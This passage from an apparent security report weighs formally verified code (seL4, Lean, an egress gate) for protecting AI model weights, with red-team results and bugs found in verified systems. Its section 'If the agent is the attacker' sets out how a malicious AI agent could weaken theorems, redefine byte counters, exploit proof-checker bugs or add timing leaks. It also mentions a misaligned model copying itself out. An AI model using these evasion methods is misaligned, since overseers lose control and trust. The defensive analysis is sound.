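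No file meets both conditions, so the theorem is true of any loader, even one that sends the weights straight to the network card. The proof assistant will accept the theorem, and the list of axioms it depends on won't show the conflict, because a theorem's conditions aren't axioms. In a real project, the two conditions might be in source files that nobody reads together. The theorem about power cuts in the xv6 project was empty for a similar reason.

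Reviewers could catch this by asking the agent to prove that one specific checkpoint meets the conditions, which it couldn't do. They could also remove the tag comparison from the loader and rerun the proof. If the proof still passes, the theorem doesn't establish that the loader checks tags. Even with the numbering fixed, a loader that rejects every file would satisfy the theorem, so the specification must also require that genuine checkpoints load.

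Agents can help write specifications, at least for small programs. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* reports that Claude Code's specifications were "arguably valid" for 98.8 percent of problems in a Lean benchmark. Some of the benchmark's own specifications were evidently wrong, because the study had to limit some of its scores to the problems with correct specifications.

*Vero* (2026), a test of whether agents can build whole verified projects, gives credit only when the agent proves every specification. A partial score can mislead because easy specifications can inflate it, and an unproved specification may mean that the code is wrong.

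Software can check for hidden assumptions in proofs after every change. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did this for xv6 with an automatic job that rechecked the proofs and listed the axioms the main theorem depends on.

### Keeping proofs up to date

Serving software changes every week, and a small edit to verified code can break many proofs. In the reference design, most changes would affect only the confined AI stack, which has no proofs. But a new checkpoint format would require changes to the loader, and a new kind of message would require changes to the gate.

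The gate described earlier keeps a counter $c$ equal to $s$, the number of bytes it has sent. Suppose a developer adds an 8-byte field to each message and lets the AI stack fill it in. For a message that was originally $n$ bytes, the gate now sends $n+8$ bytes but adds only $n$ to the counter. $s=c$ is no longer true, so every proof that uses it fails.

The right repair is to count the extra bytes. But an agent could instead redefine $s$ to exclude the new field, and all the proofs would pass again. At 1,000 messages a second, a malicious stack could then send 64,000 uncounted bits a second. That is about half the safe rate for the whole service in the earlier example, which required that stealing the weights take at least two years.

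*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) warns about repairs in which a weaker theorem or an extra condition lets the checker accept the wrong property. The original proof of CertiGC, a verified garbage collector, didn't cover data that programs can change after creating it. Such changes can make older objects point to newer ones, which broke an invariant the proofs relied on. OpenAI's Codex agent read the project, edited the proofs, ran the build and suggested new lemmas until the proofs passed. The paper presents this as supervised maintenance that the agent could not have done alone.

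Repairing a proof seems easier for agents than writing one, since the broken proof still shows the intended approach. Agents completed 43 of Xu and Odersky's 48 repair tasks and needed help with 8 percent of them, compared with 20 percent when proving a theorem from scratch.

In one of these tasks, the researchers had added data that programs could change, which broke proofs throughout the project. The agent worked on one file for 14 minutes and fixed ten problems, but it reported that one theorem had become impossible to prove because the new rules let a program read data it had no permission to use. The human agreed and told the agent to add the missing permission check. If the agent had weakened the theorem instead, the mistake would have stayed in the design.

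Moving a few lines of code into a helper function can break a proof even if the program behaves exactly as before, but many of these breaks are trivial to repair. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) tested a simple automatic repair that changes one name in the proof. The repair fixed 109 of 142 failures caused by changes in a program's structure, with a median edit of two tokens. Among proofs of 10 to 30 lines, those written by specialised models still worked after 43 percent of the program changes, compared with 11 percent for the benchmark's reference proofs.

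*Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes a tool that finds compiler bugs through testing, fixes the code and then updates any proofs the fix affects. The researchers knew of no earlier system that did this, so little is known about how well this approach works over several years of changes.

Rechecking all of Philipp's proofs takes hours, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich watched for slow proofs because these delayed all later work. A project that releases every two weeks can easily wait a few hours, but one that changes as often as vLLM couldn't wait that long for every change.

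### If the agent is the attacker

If a developer uses its own model to write the code that guards the model's weights, the developer has to consider that the model, or someone who has tampered with it, may have put flaws in the code deliberately. The reference manual for Lean distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to deceive the reader. It puts AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious group, and recommends stricter checks as the risk increases.

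| Check | What it catches | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | Gaps in this proof | Gaps in other proofs that it relies on |
| List of axioms | Gaps and added assumptions anywhere beneath the theorem | Code that records a theorem without checking it |
| lean4checker, which replays the stored proofs | Most such code | Corrupted proof files, or code that changes what the theorem means |
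| comparator, which tests the proof against a separate copy of the theorem | Both of these | A bug in the checker or the sandbox, or a badly chosen theorem |

With comparator, a person writes the theorem in a file the agent can't change. The tool builds the agent's proof in a sandbox, because building a Lean project can run any program its author included. It then rechecks the proof outside the sandbox and confirms that it proves the theorem in the trusted file, so the agent can't substitute a weaker theorem unnoticed. According to comparator's instructions, this protection fails if someone has already compiled the agent's files on the same machine, because compiling them could have altered the trusted file.

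All of these checks depend on Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each proof. Researchers found serious bugs in the kernel in July 2026. One bug, which Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, could make the kernel accept a false theorem. According to Lean (2026), comparator's users were safe because the attack had to run in the same process as the kernel.

Six days later, Lean's developers fixed a more serious bug that Ramana Kumar had discovered. The kernel didn't check certain unused parts of a definition, so it could be made to accept any statement, even when the proof was checked with comparator. Another checker, nanoda, didn't have this bug because Chris Bailey had written it independently in Rust. But nanoda had an unrelated bug, and Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both. *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* reports that a false proof passed a version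 of nanoda only a week old.

Two checkers are still safer than one, because an attacker has to find a bug in each and exploit both bugs before anyone fixes either. Lean's developers host several independent checkers, partly because disagreements between them reveal bugs. Code outside the kernel can also mislead people. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean's check marks next to a nonsensical proof that exploited a flaw in a text-handling function.

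A malicious agent could exploit the translation from code to theorem, even if the proof checker has no bugs. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) examined hax, the tool that translates libcrux's Rust code into F* for proof, and built five attacks on cryptographic code. In each, the Rust program compiled, passed its tests and went through the translation without warnings, but had a hidden security flaw. In some cases, the translated program behaved differently from the Rust one, so a correct proof about the translation would not have shown that the Rust program was correct.

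An agent can also write a program that meets its specification and still leaks the key. If the loader's theorem doesn't cover timing, the agent can add delays that depend on the key, and every checker will correctly accept the proof. Including timing in the theorem would rule out this leak, but the program could still leak the key through other effects the theorem omits.

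## Attacks on verified systems and defects found in them

Software can be vulnerable even when its proof is valid, so tests by skilled attackers are useful evidence. The most thorough published tests come from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Researchers used formal methods to rebuild the software of drones, a helicopter and ground vehicles, and a professional red team tried to break in at each stage.

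### The HACMS vehicles before and after

Under the rules described in *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), the red team could not touch the vehicles but had their full design and source code, and the hardware was assumed to work correctly. At the start, the team had six weeks to examine the unmodified vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them.

The red team easily took over the quadcopter in flight by connecting to it, making it ignore its operator and crashing the operator's computer. The programme's other aircraft, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, is a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the red team compromised the helicopter in 2013 enough that they could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

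In the first 18-month phase, researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in Ivory, a language from Galois that produces memory-safe C. They proved that the new software would discard any command that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. The red team spent another six weeks with the source code and design documents but couldn't disrupt the quadcopter wirelessly.

The second phase was closer to what an AI server needs. The quadcopter now had one computer for flying and another for its mission. On the mission computer, seL4 kept the verified communication software in one compartment and an ordinary copy of Linux, which ran the camera software, in another. The red team received administrator rights inside Linux. After six weeks it had neither escaped from the compartment nor disrupted the vehicle. In one test it attacked from inside Linux during flight and destroyed the camera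 application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

The design resembles the egress gate. A small cryptographic component held the keys and was the only connection between Linux, the radio link and the flight computer. Such a system contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one wrong capability could open another route. A tool called CAmkES therefore generated the configuration from a description of the components, along with proofs that the configuration matched the description.

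Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that most of the tool that assembled the final system was unverified. The helicopter's flight computer also ran an unverified commercial operating system because its hardware required it. The team accepted this because the mission computer isolated the flight computer from the outside world.

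In February 2017 the helicopter flew a route near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot aboard. During the flight, malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. They compromised some subsystems but didn't affect the flight, and the pilot never touched the controls.

### What the red team could still do

The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the rebuilt vehicles with unprecedented security against many important types of attack, but it also describes vulnerabilities that remained at the end.

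One of the air vehicles could leave the area its geofence software was supposed to keep it inside. A ground vehicle could be made to hit obstacles because its software had a poor model of how quickly it could slow down. In both cases the specification did not express what the designers wanted. The geofence flaw is awkward for the programme because researchers had added the geofence in the last phase as a high-assurance safeguard against faults in other software.

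The vehicles' communications also had weaknesses, largely because the programme had put much of communications security out of scope. Some engineers misunderstood what the verification tools guaranteed and built systems that were less secure than they thought. Draper Laboratory concluded that non-experts needed help to check whether a formal guarantee matched the security property they wanted.

### What the tests measured

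HACMS tested whether an attacker who controlled one compartment of a small embedded computer could take over a vehicle, which is mainly a test of integrity. The red team had no use for a covert timing channel out of the quadcopter's Linux compartment, because that compartment contained the WiFi link and a program there could already send out any data it had. On an AI server, the compartment under attack holds the weights, and a covert timing channel could carry them past the gate. The tests are therefore good evidence that seL4 can protect the gate from a compromised AI stack, but weak evidence that it can stop the stack from leaking the weights.

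The rules also left out some of the main threats to a laboratory, such as bribed staff and stolen credentials. Cofer and colleagues treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, even one that would destroy the aircraft, and had no simple defence against someone who stole an authorised user's identity.

Six weeks of work by a professional team probably falls between RAND's SL2 and SL3, far below SL5. The number of tests was small too. If an attack of this size had a 30 percent chance of success, two independent attempts would both fail with probability

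$$(1-0.3)^2 = 0.49.$$

Two failed attacks on the quadcopter therefore couldn't establish much by themselves. They are more convincing alongside the proof because it explains why they failed.

In August 2021 DARPA took a HACMS quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, and for the first time invited anyone to try to take it over. DARPA's Ray Richards told Air Force Magazine that nobody succeeded. A video at the event showed hackers hijacking a conventional quadcopter through an unpatched flaw in its camera. They overwrote the encryption keys that protected its link to the ground and flew it back to their own base, according to Potomac Officers Club's *DARPA Showcases Hacker Proof Software at 2021 DEF CON* (2021).

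The challenge drew a wider group of attackers than the red team, but it ran only for the few days of a convention. Anyone who already knew of a flaw in seL4 would also have had good reason not to reveal it there.

### Where seL4 runs today

seL4 has since moved into commercial products. Heiser lists electric cars from the Chinese manufacturer NIO, starting with the ONVO L60 in 2024, and SureVoice, a system for communication between aircraft and the ground. He also reports that governments use seL4 in national security systems, without naming them. Most successful deployments have needed either close help from seL4's creators or several graduates of their university.

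The seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit abstracts describe more work with seL4, some of it still at the demonstration stage. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre began studying seL4 in 2016 and has worked on several products and systems that use it. Other teams are adapting seL4 for satellites, army vehicles and a small reconnaissance robot that soldiers can throw.

Andrew Ruef of the Institute for Defense Analyses describes the case closest to protecting weights, a display system that lets someone at a terminal in one security domain view and use a computer in another. A small broker is the only software with access to both domains, much as the gate is the only route out of the AI stack's compartment.

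No public report appears to describe an attacker breaking seL4's isolation in any of these deployments. This is evidence that the isolation is strong only if capable people have tried to break it and the public would have heard if they had succeeded. Defence users seldom announce break-ins, and a car thief may find it easier to attack an application or steal a key than to look for a flaw in the kernel.

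Comparisons with other systems provide limited evidence. Heiser counts about ten critical Linux exploits a year in a public vulnerability list, and notes that researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in the commercial microkernel-based systems QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx. A small kernel without a proof can therefore still have serious flaws. But QNX alone runs in more than 275 million cars, so it has probably received far more attention from attackers than seL4.

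### Bugs beside the proved code

Researchers have learned more from looking for bugs in verified software than from waiting for someone to attack it. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These are systems in which several computers cooperate to store data or agree on a result. Through code review and testing, the researchers found 16 bugs:

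| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the system to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Protocol logic that the proofs covered | 0 |

Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Chapar, for example, could return inconsistent data if the network delivered the same packet twice, because its proof assumed this wouldn't happen.

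Compilers show a similar pattern. John Regehr's tool Csmith tests compilers with randomly generated C programs. By 2011 it had found 325 bugs in various compilers, including a few in CompCert, which has a proof that it translates C correctly. Fisher and colleagues explain that CompCert's bugs were in its unverified front end and its model of the hardware. Regehr's team tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found none of the errors in the middle of the compiler that it had found in every other compiler. CompCert's developers later verified the front end.

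### The verified zlib and the runtime beneath it

In 2026 someone used AI to attack a program that AI had verified. The program, lean-zip, is a version of the widely used compression library zlib. Ten agents wrote it in Lean and proved it correct. One of its main theorems covers any data $d$ smaller than a gigabyte:

$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(d)) = d.$$

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how the blog's author gave the code to a Claude agent, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't know it was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with tools that detect memory errors, and wrote 48 malicious files by hand. In about 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on, and a way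 to crash lean-zip's archive reader.

The runtime error is a mistake in addition. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $24 + n$, where the extra 24 hold information about the array. The computer keeps only the lowest 64 bits of the sum. For the largest possible $n$,

$$24 + (2^{64}-1) \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}},$$

so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then reads a file into them as if there were room for $2^{64}-1$. A ZIP file of only 156 bytes can trigger this by claiming to contain that much data. Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had the flaw, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

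The crash happened because the archive reader didn't check the size in the file's header before trying to reserve that much memory. Nobody had proved anything about this part of the program. The theorem above wouldn't have prevented the crash either, because it covers only files that lean-zip compressed itself, and an attacker can write a file by hand.

A weight loader faces the same danger when it reads lengths from a checkpoint in untrusted storage. If engineers write the loader in Lean, they also have to trust Lean's runtime. SymCrypt avoids this flaw because the code that runs is Rust.

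### Flaws in seL4

seL4 has had a flaw in a configuration that researchers had verified. In November 2012 they finished a proof of confidentiality that had taken three and a half person-years. They warned that it might miss information left in a part of the processor that the kernel never reads. Within a month, as Murray and van Oorschot recount, Anna Lyons found a real example on the ARMv6 processor used for the proof.

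That processor keeps a hidden flag to help programs update shared data safely. One instruction sets the flag, and another stores a value only if the flag is still set. seL4 didn't clear the flag when it switched between programs, so one program could pass a single bit to the next by setting the flag or leaving it alone. The next program could read the bit by trying the second instruction. The formal model of the hardware omitted the flag, so the proof was valid despite the leak. The team then began using a fuller model of the processor to look for other state left behind in this way.

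Ordinary bugs have also been found in configurations without a proof. The release notes for seL4 13.0.0 describe a null-pointer error that let a program crash the kernel when seL4 ran virtual machines on several Arm cores. The functional-correctness proof doesn't cover multicore configurations like this one, which an AI server would probably need.

### Why verified systems fail

These defects have four main causes, and each could have a counterpart on a server that holds weights.

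| Cause | Examples | Possible counterpart on an AI server | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False assumption | seL4's leftover mark; CompCert's hardware model | A GPU buffer that the hardware model omits | Run the same tests on the model and the machine |
| Wrong specification | HACMS geofence and braking; 3 bugs in distributed systems | A gate that limits answers but doesn't count error messages | Ask people who didn't write the specification to attack it |
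| Unverified neighbouring code | Lean's runtime and lean-zip's archive reader; CompCert's front end; 11 bugs in distributed systems | A loader that trusts the lengths in a file header | Fuzz the code on both sides of the boundary |
| Faulty or misused tool | 2 bugs in distributed systems; HACMS engineers who overestimated their tools | A build that skips a proof but reports success | Rerun every proof with a second checker |

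These causes overlap, as with Chapar's packet bug, which was in unverified code but also made one of the proof's assumptions false. Failures described earlier had the same kinds of causes. The memory-bus attacks broke hardware assumptions, libcrux had errors in its specifications and unverified code, Philipp's SSH program had proofs that didn't cover the protocol's rules, and Lean's kernel was a faulty tool.

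Every defect in a verified system must have one of these causes, because a valid proof with true assumptions rules out everything its specification forbids. How often each cause occurs is more informative. In the distributed systems, 11 of the 16 bugs were in unverified neighbouring code, which ordinary testing can reach. The wrong specification in the HACMS geofence was harder to test for, because a tester would have to know what the designers intended.

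### AI searches for flaws in verified kernels

No group appears to have published a test in which a 2026 AI system attacked seL4 or another verified kernel. None of the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit abstracts reports one, though companies and intelligence agencies may have run such tests privately. The nearest public substitutes are the lean-zip experiment and the search that found a bug in Lean's proof checker with GPT-5.6 Sol's help. Both found flaws in software that the proofs relied on.

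A more relevant test would repeat the second HACMS phase on a server. AI agents would get seL4's source code and full control of a Linux virtual machine, and try to reach another compartment or send it a secret. Running the same agents against a verified configuration and an unverified multicore one would show how much difference the proof makes. The developer would also have to include the boot code and the IOMMU set-up in the test, because an attacker who had read the proofs would start there.

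### What a proof is worth to its users

Murray and van Oorschot argue that users often get less from a proof than they expect. In February 2018 they found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", even though the project denies such claims on its website. The theorems are also hard for experts to understand. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week's work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it.

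Their more original point is that engineers may change a program or restrict how people can use it to make a proof possible, and users have to live with those changes even if the proof's assumptions turn out to be false. In 2018, seL4's confidentiality theorem required operators to turn off interrupts, the signals that devices send when they need attention, so drivers had to keep checking their devices instead. The restriction makes sense for a system that must block every covert signal, but the theorem didn't apply without it, even for someone who only wanted to keep memory separate. The proof also required a new scheduler, which might have introduced timing channels that the proof couldn't detect.

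Murray and van Oorschot describe a theoretical worst case in which the changes that make a proof work stop no real attacks. HACMS is strong evidence against this for seL4, because the kernel's proven isolation contained the red team. Murray and van Oorschot also ask how much a proof is worth once one of its assumptions fails. They expect it to keep some value but know of no way to measure how much.

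Other researchers have given partial answers, though not as direct replies to the paper. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* argues that a proof makes its assumptions explicit, so developers know where to concentrate their testing. Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, a company that sells an operating system based on seL4, argues in his summit abstract that security should make attacks so expensive that adversaries go elsewhere, which doesn't require perfection.

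The bug studies support the first of these arguments. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool that focused on the boundary between verified and unverified code and could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The proofs did not prevent those bugs, but they narrowed the search enough for a simple tool to find most of them. Someone still has to do that testing, and Murray and van Oorschot observe that few people outside certification laboratories have an incentive to check a proof's assumptions. A developer protecting its own weights does have that incentive.

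## Whether laboratories could adopt verified code in time

No frontier laboratory appears to have announced that a formally verified kernel or egress gate protects its weights. Some probably run verified code without having chosen it, since Python and Linux include cryptography from HACL*, and AWS builds its isolation engine into its newest servers. Adopting the reference design would be a deliberate and disruptive project. The case for it depends on six claims:

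1. The code at the boundary changes rarely enough for proofs about it to last.
2. AI is making proofs cheap.
3. Chip makers will open or verify the firmware underneath.
4. Researchers and customers can live with the restrictions.
5. Software flaws are worth closing even though a thief could bribe an employee or break into the building.
6. The work can finish before attackers with AI can reliably break software that depends on ordinary patching.

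### How often the trusted code changes

In 1979 the computer scientists DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that someone sufficiently fanatical might spend two or three years verifying a program if it then stayed the same, but that real programs always change. Donaldson (2026) revisits their objection in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*. He spent twelve years on formal methods before turning mainly to fuzzing because proofs didn't scale. He cites a change to seL4 that gave programs a new way to reply to their callers and required about a person-year of work to repair the proofs.

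The reference design avoids most proof repair because the confined AI stack has no proofs and the gate should rarely change. However, each new generation of servers may need different IOMMU set-up code, so that code may need new proofs more often than the gate does.

The choice of proof tool also affects how long a proof keeps working. Tools such as Dafny pass most of the reasoning to an automatic solver, which can fail after a change as small as renaming a variable. According to Donaldson, AWS has said this instability hindered Dafny's adoption, and the engineers behind its verified authorization engine reported that fragile proofs delayed deployments. He suggests that an AI agent could watch for such failures and adjust the proof until it passes. That seems realistic given how well agents already repair proofs, as long as the agent can't change the theorem.

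GPU kernels are poor candidates for formal verification. Veit (2026), in *Kernel Contracts*, observes that every machine-learning kernel has an implicit contract about what it computes, but hardly anyone writes it down. When two kernels give different results, there is no formal reference for deciding which is right. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests verifying that fused kernels can't leak data. Confining the kernels is easier, because verifying them would first require writing many of the missing specifications, for code that engineers keep rewriting to make it faster.

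Donaldson is more hopeful about the rest of the serving software. He and colleagues at Imperial College London and EPFL have begun Keystone, a project to build verified software for serving language models. He argues that this software has an unusually clean specification, because a language model's next token is a well-defined function of the weights and the preceding tokens. The team aims to prove that a fast server, which reuses earlier computations and handles many requests together, still computes that function.

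A proof like that would supply the approved-answer function $f$ that the confidentiality rule needs. But the team will have to deal with rounding, which makes the outputs of real GPUs differ slightly from those of the mathematical function. Keystone's stated concerns are correct answers, service failures and isolation between customers, so a successful proof wouldn't necessarily limit how fast weights could leave.

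### What cheaper proofs change

Kleppmann explains the rarity of formal verification in economic terms. For most software, the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of proving their absence, partly because users bear the cost of the bugs. Stolen weights are different because the developer bears much of the loss. If a proof reduces the chance of theft by $p$, and a theft would cost the developer $L$, the proof is worth its cost $C$ when

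$$pL > C.$$

Verifying the trusted components of the reference design would take roughly 3 to 9 person-years at seL4's rate. At six person-years and an assumed $400,000 per person-year, the proof's cost $C$ is $2.4 million. If the loss from a theft $L$ is $200 million, roughly the estimated cost of training Gemini Ultra, the proof must reduce the chance of theft by 1.2 percentage points to pay for itself. If proof labour fell tenfold, the required reduction would be 0.12 points.

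A frontier laboratory could therefore have afforded these proofs before AI made them cheaper. The bigger obstacle may have been a shortage of people who can write them, since Kleppmann guesses that there are only a few hundred in the world. AI directly eases that shortage. Donaldson had never used Lean before he proved a sizeable theorem with an AI model's help, and he says the models became much more capable in late 2025. He warns that only people with access to the best models benefit, but frontier laboratories have that access because they build the models.

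However, he expects AI to produce fewer people with deep expertise and many more who know just enough to be effective. That is fine for writing proofs, because a checker catches the mistakes, but more worrying for specifications, where somebody has to notice, for example, that a theorem about the gate doesn't count error messages.

Kleppmann suspects that culture will soon hold verification back more than technology does. In the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit abstracts, Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10 calls the remaining obstacles "largely self-inflicted". He says researchers in his field promised too much, built tools that are painful to use and barely work together, and stayed in the lab when customers needed support.

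Slides from HCSS (2026), a conference on high-confidence software, describe similar difficulties in US defence projects, where formal methods need specialists, unusual tools and deliberate coordination between the verification experts and the development team. This fits Heiser's account of how much expert help most seL4 deployments needed. AI can make the tools easier to use, but the serving team and the verification team still have to agree on what may pass through the gate.

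### What the SL5 Standard asks of chip makers

The nonprofit SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, dated March 2026, concentrates on work that has to start years ahead, such as buildings and chips. Its acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, with a disclaimer that being listed is not an endorsement.

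The standard calls for an AI chip that protects itself even if an attacker controls the host computer it is plugged into. The chip must have its own identity key, set in hardware during manufacture. It must be able to deny the host access to its memory, encrypt its links to other chips, refuse unsigned code, and resist or detect physical tampering. Manufacturers have to design these features in before tapeout, when they send the finished design to the factory, so a laboratory that waits until the chips are on sale is too late to have them added.

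The standard notes that the threat models of current commercial chips exclude physical attacks, and it lists whether suitable chips will be available in time as an open question. It recommends that laboratories test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, for instance by checking that they reject unsigned firmware. But its main recommendations don't include formally verifying that firmware, and a laboratory could follow them all while still depending on firmware it can't read.

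Chip makers have little commercial reason to offer more. A panel description in the seL4 Foundation's abstracts outlines a deadlock in formal verification generally: companies won't invest without a market, the market won't grow unless authorities require the technology, and authorities won't require it until it matures.

European law may ease this deadlock for operating systems. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, sets security requirements for digital products sold in the EU. June Andronick of Proofcraft reports that the body writing the operating-system standard has accepted her three proposals on formal verification, covering functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality. Before that, the maker of a verified system would also have had to produce weaker evidence, such as results from a tool that looks for memory errors. The standard is not yet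 final, and it gives NVIDIA no obvious reason to verify GPU firmware.

The claim that chip makers will open or verify their firmware in time is therefore the weakest of the six, but protecting the weights only partly depends on it. If the gate is a separate machine with a hardware limit on outgoing traffic, faulty GPU firmware can't send weights through it faster than that limit. The firmware still matters if an attacker has physical access or if a secret is small enough to get out under the limit.

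### Who would accept the restrictions

The SL5 Standard would cut laboratories' most sensitive networks off from the internet. It would also ban interactive programming inside the Weight Enclaves and require two authorised people to be present in the secure areas at all times. It is meant mainly for laboratories close to automating their own AI research, so these rules would restrict the work those laboratories most want to speed up.

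To reduce the delay, the standard moves experiments away from the weights. A model inside an enclave could design an experiment and write its code. The code would then run in a confined environment elsewhere on the isolated network, without waiting for full human review. This works when the experiment trains a new, small model, but not when a researcher needs to examine the protected model itself.

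Most of this inconvenience comes from isolation rather than verification. Researchers would face the same limit on outgoing data if the gate were unverified. Verification adds a delay when someone wants to change the gate, which should be rare.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a facility that only serves trained models. It divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. An outgoing diode can still carry weights, so the exchanges between the parts also need protocols, and RAND wants formal proofs of them.

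In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible, but it now claims that this kind of facility can reach SL5 with proven technologies. The claim is easier to believe because the facility does so little, with fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. RAND accepts that these limits make it unsuitable for general use and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also recommends starting detailed design and prototyping, so it is claiming that the necessary technologies exist, not that a working facility does.

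A government customer whose model rarely changes could tolerate these limits much more easily than a laboratory that updates its public service every two weeks. That kind of customer is probably the most realistic first user of the whole reference design.

### Whether software is the way in

A verified gate has little value if a thief can pay an administrator to carry out a disk. Suppose a laboratory has a 10 percent chance each year of losing its weights through a software flaw and, independently, a 10 percent chance through its staff or a break-in. The total chance is

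$$1-(0.9)(0.9)=19\%.$$

Closing the software route completely would reduce the total risk to 10 percent. If better AI raised the chance of a successful software attack to 40 percent, the total would be 46 percent, and closing that route would again reduce it to 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the case for verification gets stronger as AI improves. AI makes it easier to find a flaw in vLLM, but it does much less to make bribery easier.

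The gate also limits some insiders. An engineer who has full control of the AI stack but can't change the gate is no better able to get past it than malicious software in the same compartment. The SL5 Standard also treats AI models as insiders, since a misaligned model might try to copy itself out, but the standard's first draft has no measures specific to that threat.

Dougherty's *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* makes a modest case for proof, arguing that it leaves an attacker with only side channels and whatever the specification omits. On this view, proof is one layer of defence, and a laboratory that relied on it instead of vetting staff would be worse off.

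### How fast attackers are improving

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) puts the doubling time of AI's cybersecurity capabilities at five months. In September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Open-source maintainers have noticed the change too. Alistair Woodman of the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation writes in the seL4 Foundation's abstracts that AI code analysis produced annoying junk reports in early 2025 but was uncovering critical vulnerabilities by early 2026.

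Defenders can use the same models. RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026) calls for experts to meet in cycles of four to six weeks, review what AI-assisted searches such as Glasswing and Daybreak have found, and write guidance for infrastructure operators. A laboratory has an advantage over attackers because it can search its own code before deploying it, though it has less of one with NVIDIA's closed libraries.

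Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI-written proofs could free defenders from racing to patch each new flaw. Galois sells formal methods, and its argument applies only to verified code. In the reference design, verifying only some of the code may be enough for confidentiality, because the gate's limit still applies to an attacker who exploits an unpatched flaw in vLLM.

The gate's small size also makes it more attractive to search for bugs with AI instead of proving the code correct. By the rule of thumb that Heiser cites, a thousand-line gate would start with one to three bugs, and an intensive AI search might find all of them in a few days. But nobody would know whether it had found them all, and that uncertainty is the main reason to pay for a proof when the attacker is a state that can spend years looking.

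### How much time cheaper proofs would save

Suppose a team of six people builds and verifies the key-release component, the loader and the gate. The following durations are assumptions chosen for illustration. The team spends $S=6$ months on the specification and design, and $P=12$ months on code and proof, which matches the six person-years used above. Meanwhile the laboratory waits $A$ months for its hardware to arrive. Then the team spends $I=9$ months connecting everything to the real serving system, and outside attackers test it for $R=3$ months. The total is

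$$T=\max(S+P,\;A)+I+R.$$

If the laboratory buys existing chips that arrive in six months, the project takes $18+12=30$ months. Cutting the proof work $P$ tenfold, to 1.2 months, shortens the project by only 36 percent, to $7.2+12=19.2$ months.

If the laboratory instead waits 30 months for chips with the security features that the SL5 Standard calls for, the project takes 42 months either way, because the proofs are ready long before the chips are.

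The table also includes a smaller project, in which three people verify only the gate and run it on a separate machine. The estimated schedule is three months for the specification, six for code and proof, three for integration and two for testing, assuming the hardware arrives within three months. The last column applies the five-month doubling time to the shorter schedule.

| Project | Proof by hand | Proof labour cut tenfold | Finish, if started in October 2026 | Growth in attackers' AI by then |
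|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference design, existing chips | 30 months | 19 months | May 2028 | About 14 times |
| Reference design, new chips | 42 months | 42 months | April 2030 | Over 300 times |
| Gate only | 14 months | 9 months | Summer 2027 | About 3 times |

The growth figures assume that the trend continues, which it may not, and a system with 14 times the measured capability isn't 14 times as likely to break in. But the figures do show how much measured capability could grow during a delay. With existing chips and cheap proofs, the reference design would be ready within the SL5 Task Force's target period, but waiting for new chips would delay it beyond that period.

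The estimate for existing chips is also optimistic, because it leaves out the work of closing seL4's gaps on large servers. A new confidentiality proof for x86-64, a proof of the IOMMU code or a verified multicore kernel would each add work.

Further reducing the labour of proof would hardly help. Even if proofs took no time, the project with existing chips would still need 18 months. Cutting proof labour tenfold and also halving the time for specification and integration would reduce this to 13.5 months, and the team would then be waiting for the hardware. A laboratory in a hurry should therefore order its servers early and have its serving engineers help write the specification from the first week.

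Verified code would still have some value if it were finished late, because each new model has new weights to protect. Code completed in 2028 can protect models trained after that, but not a model that someone copied in 2027.

### What a laboratory could do sooner

| Measure | Likely time | What it helps against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's SL3 controls | 6–12 months | Organised criminals and insiders | Well-funded state operations |
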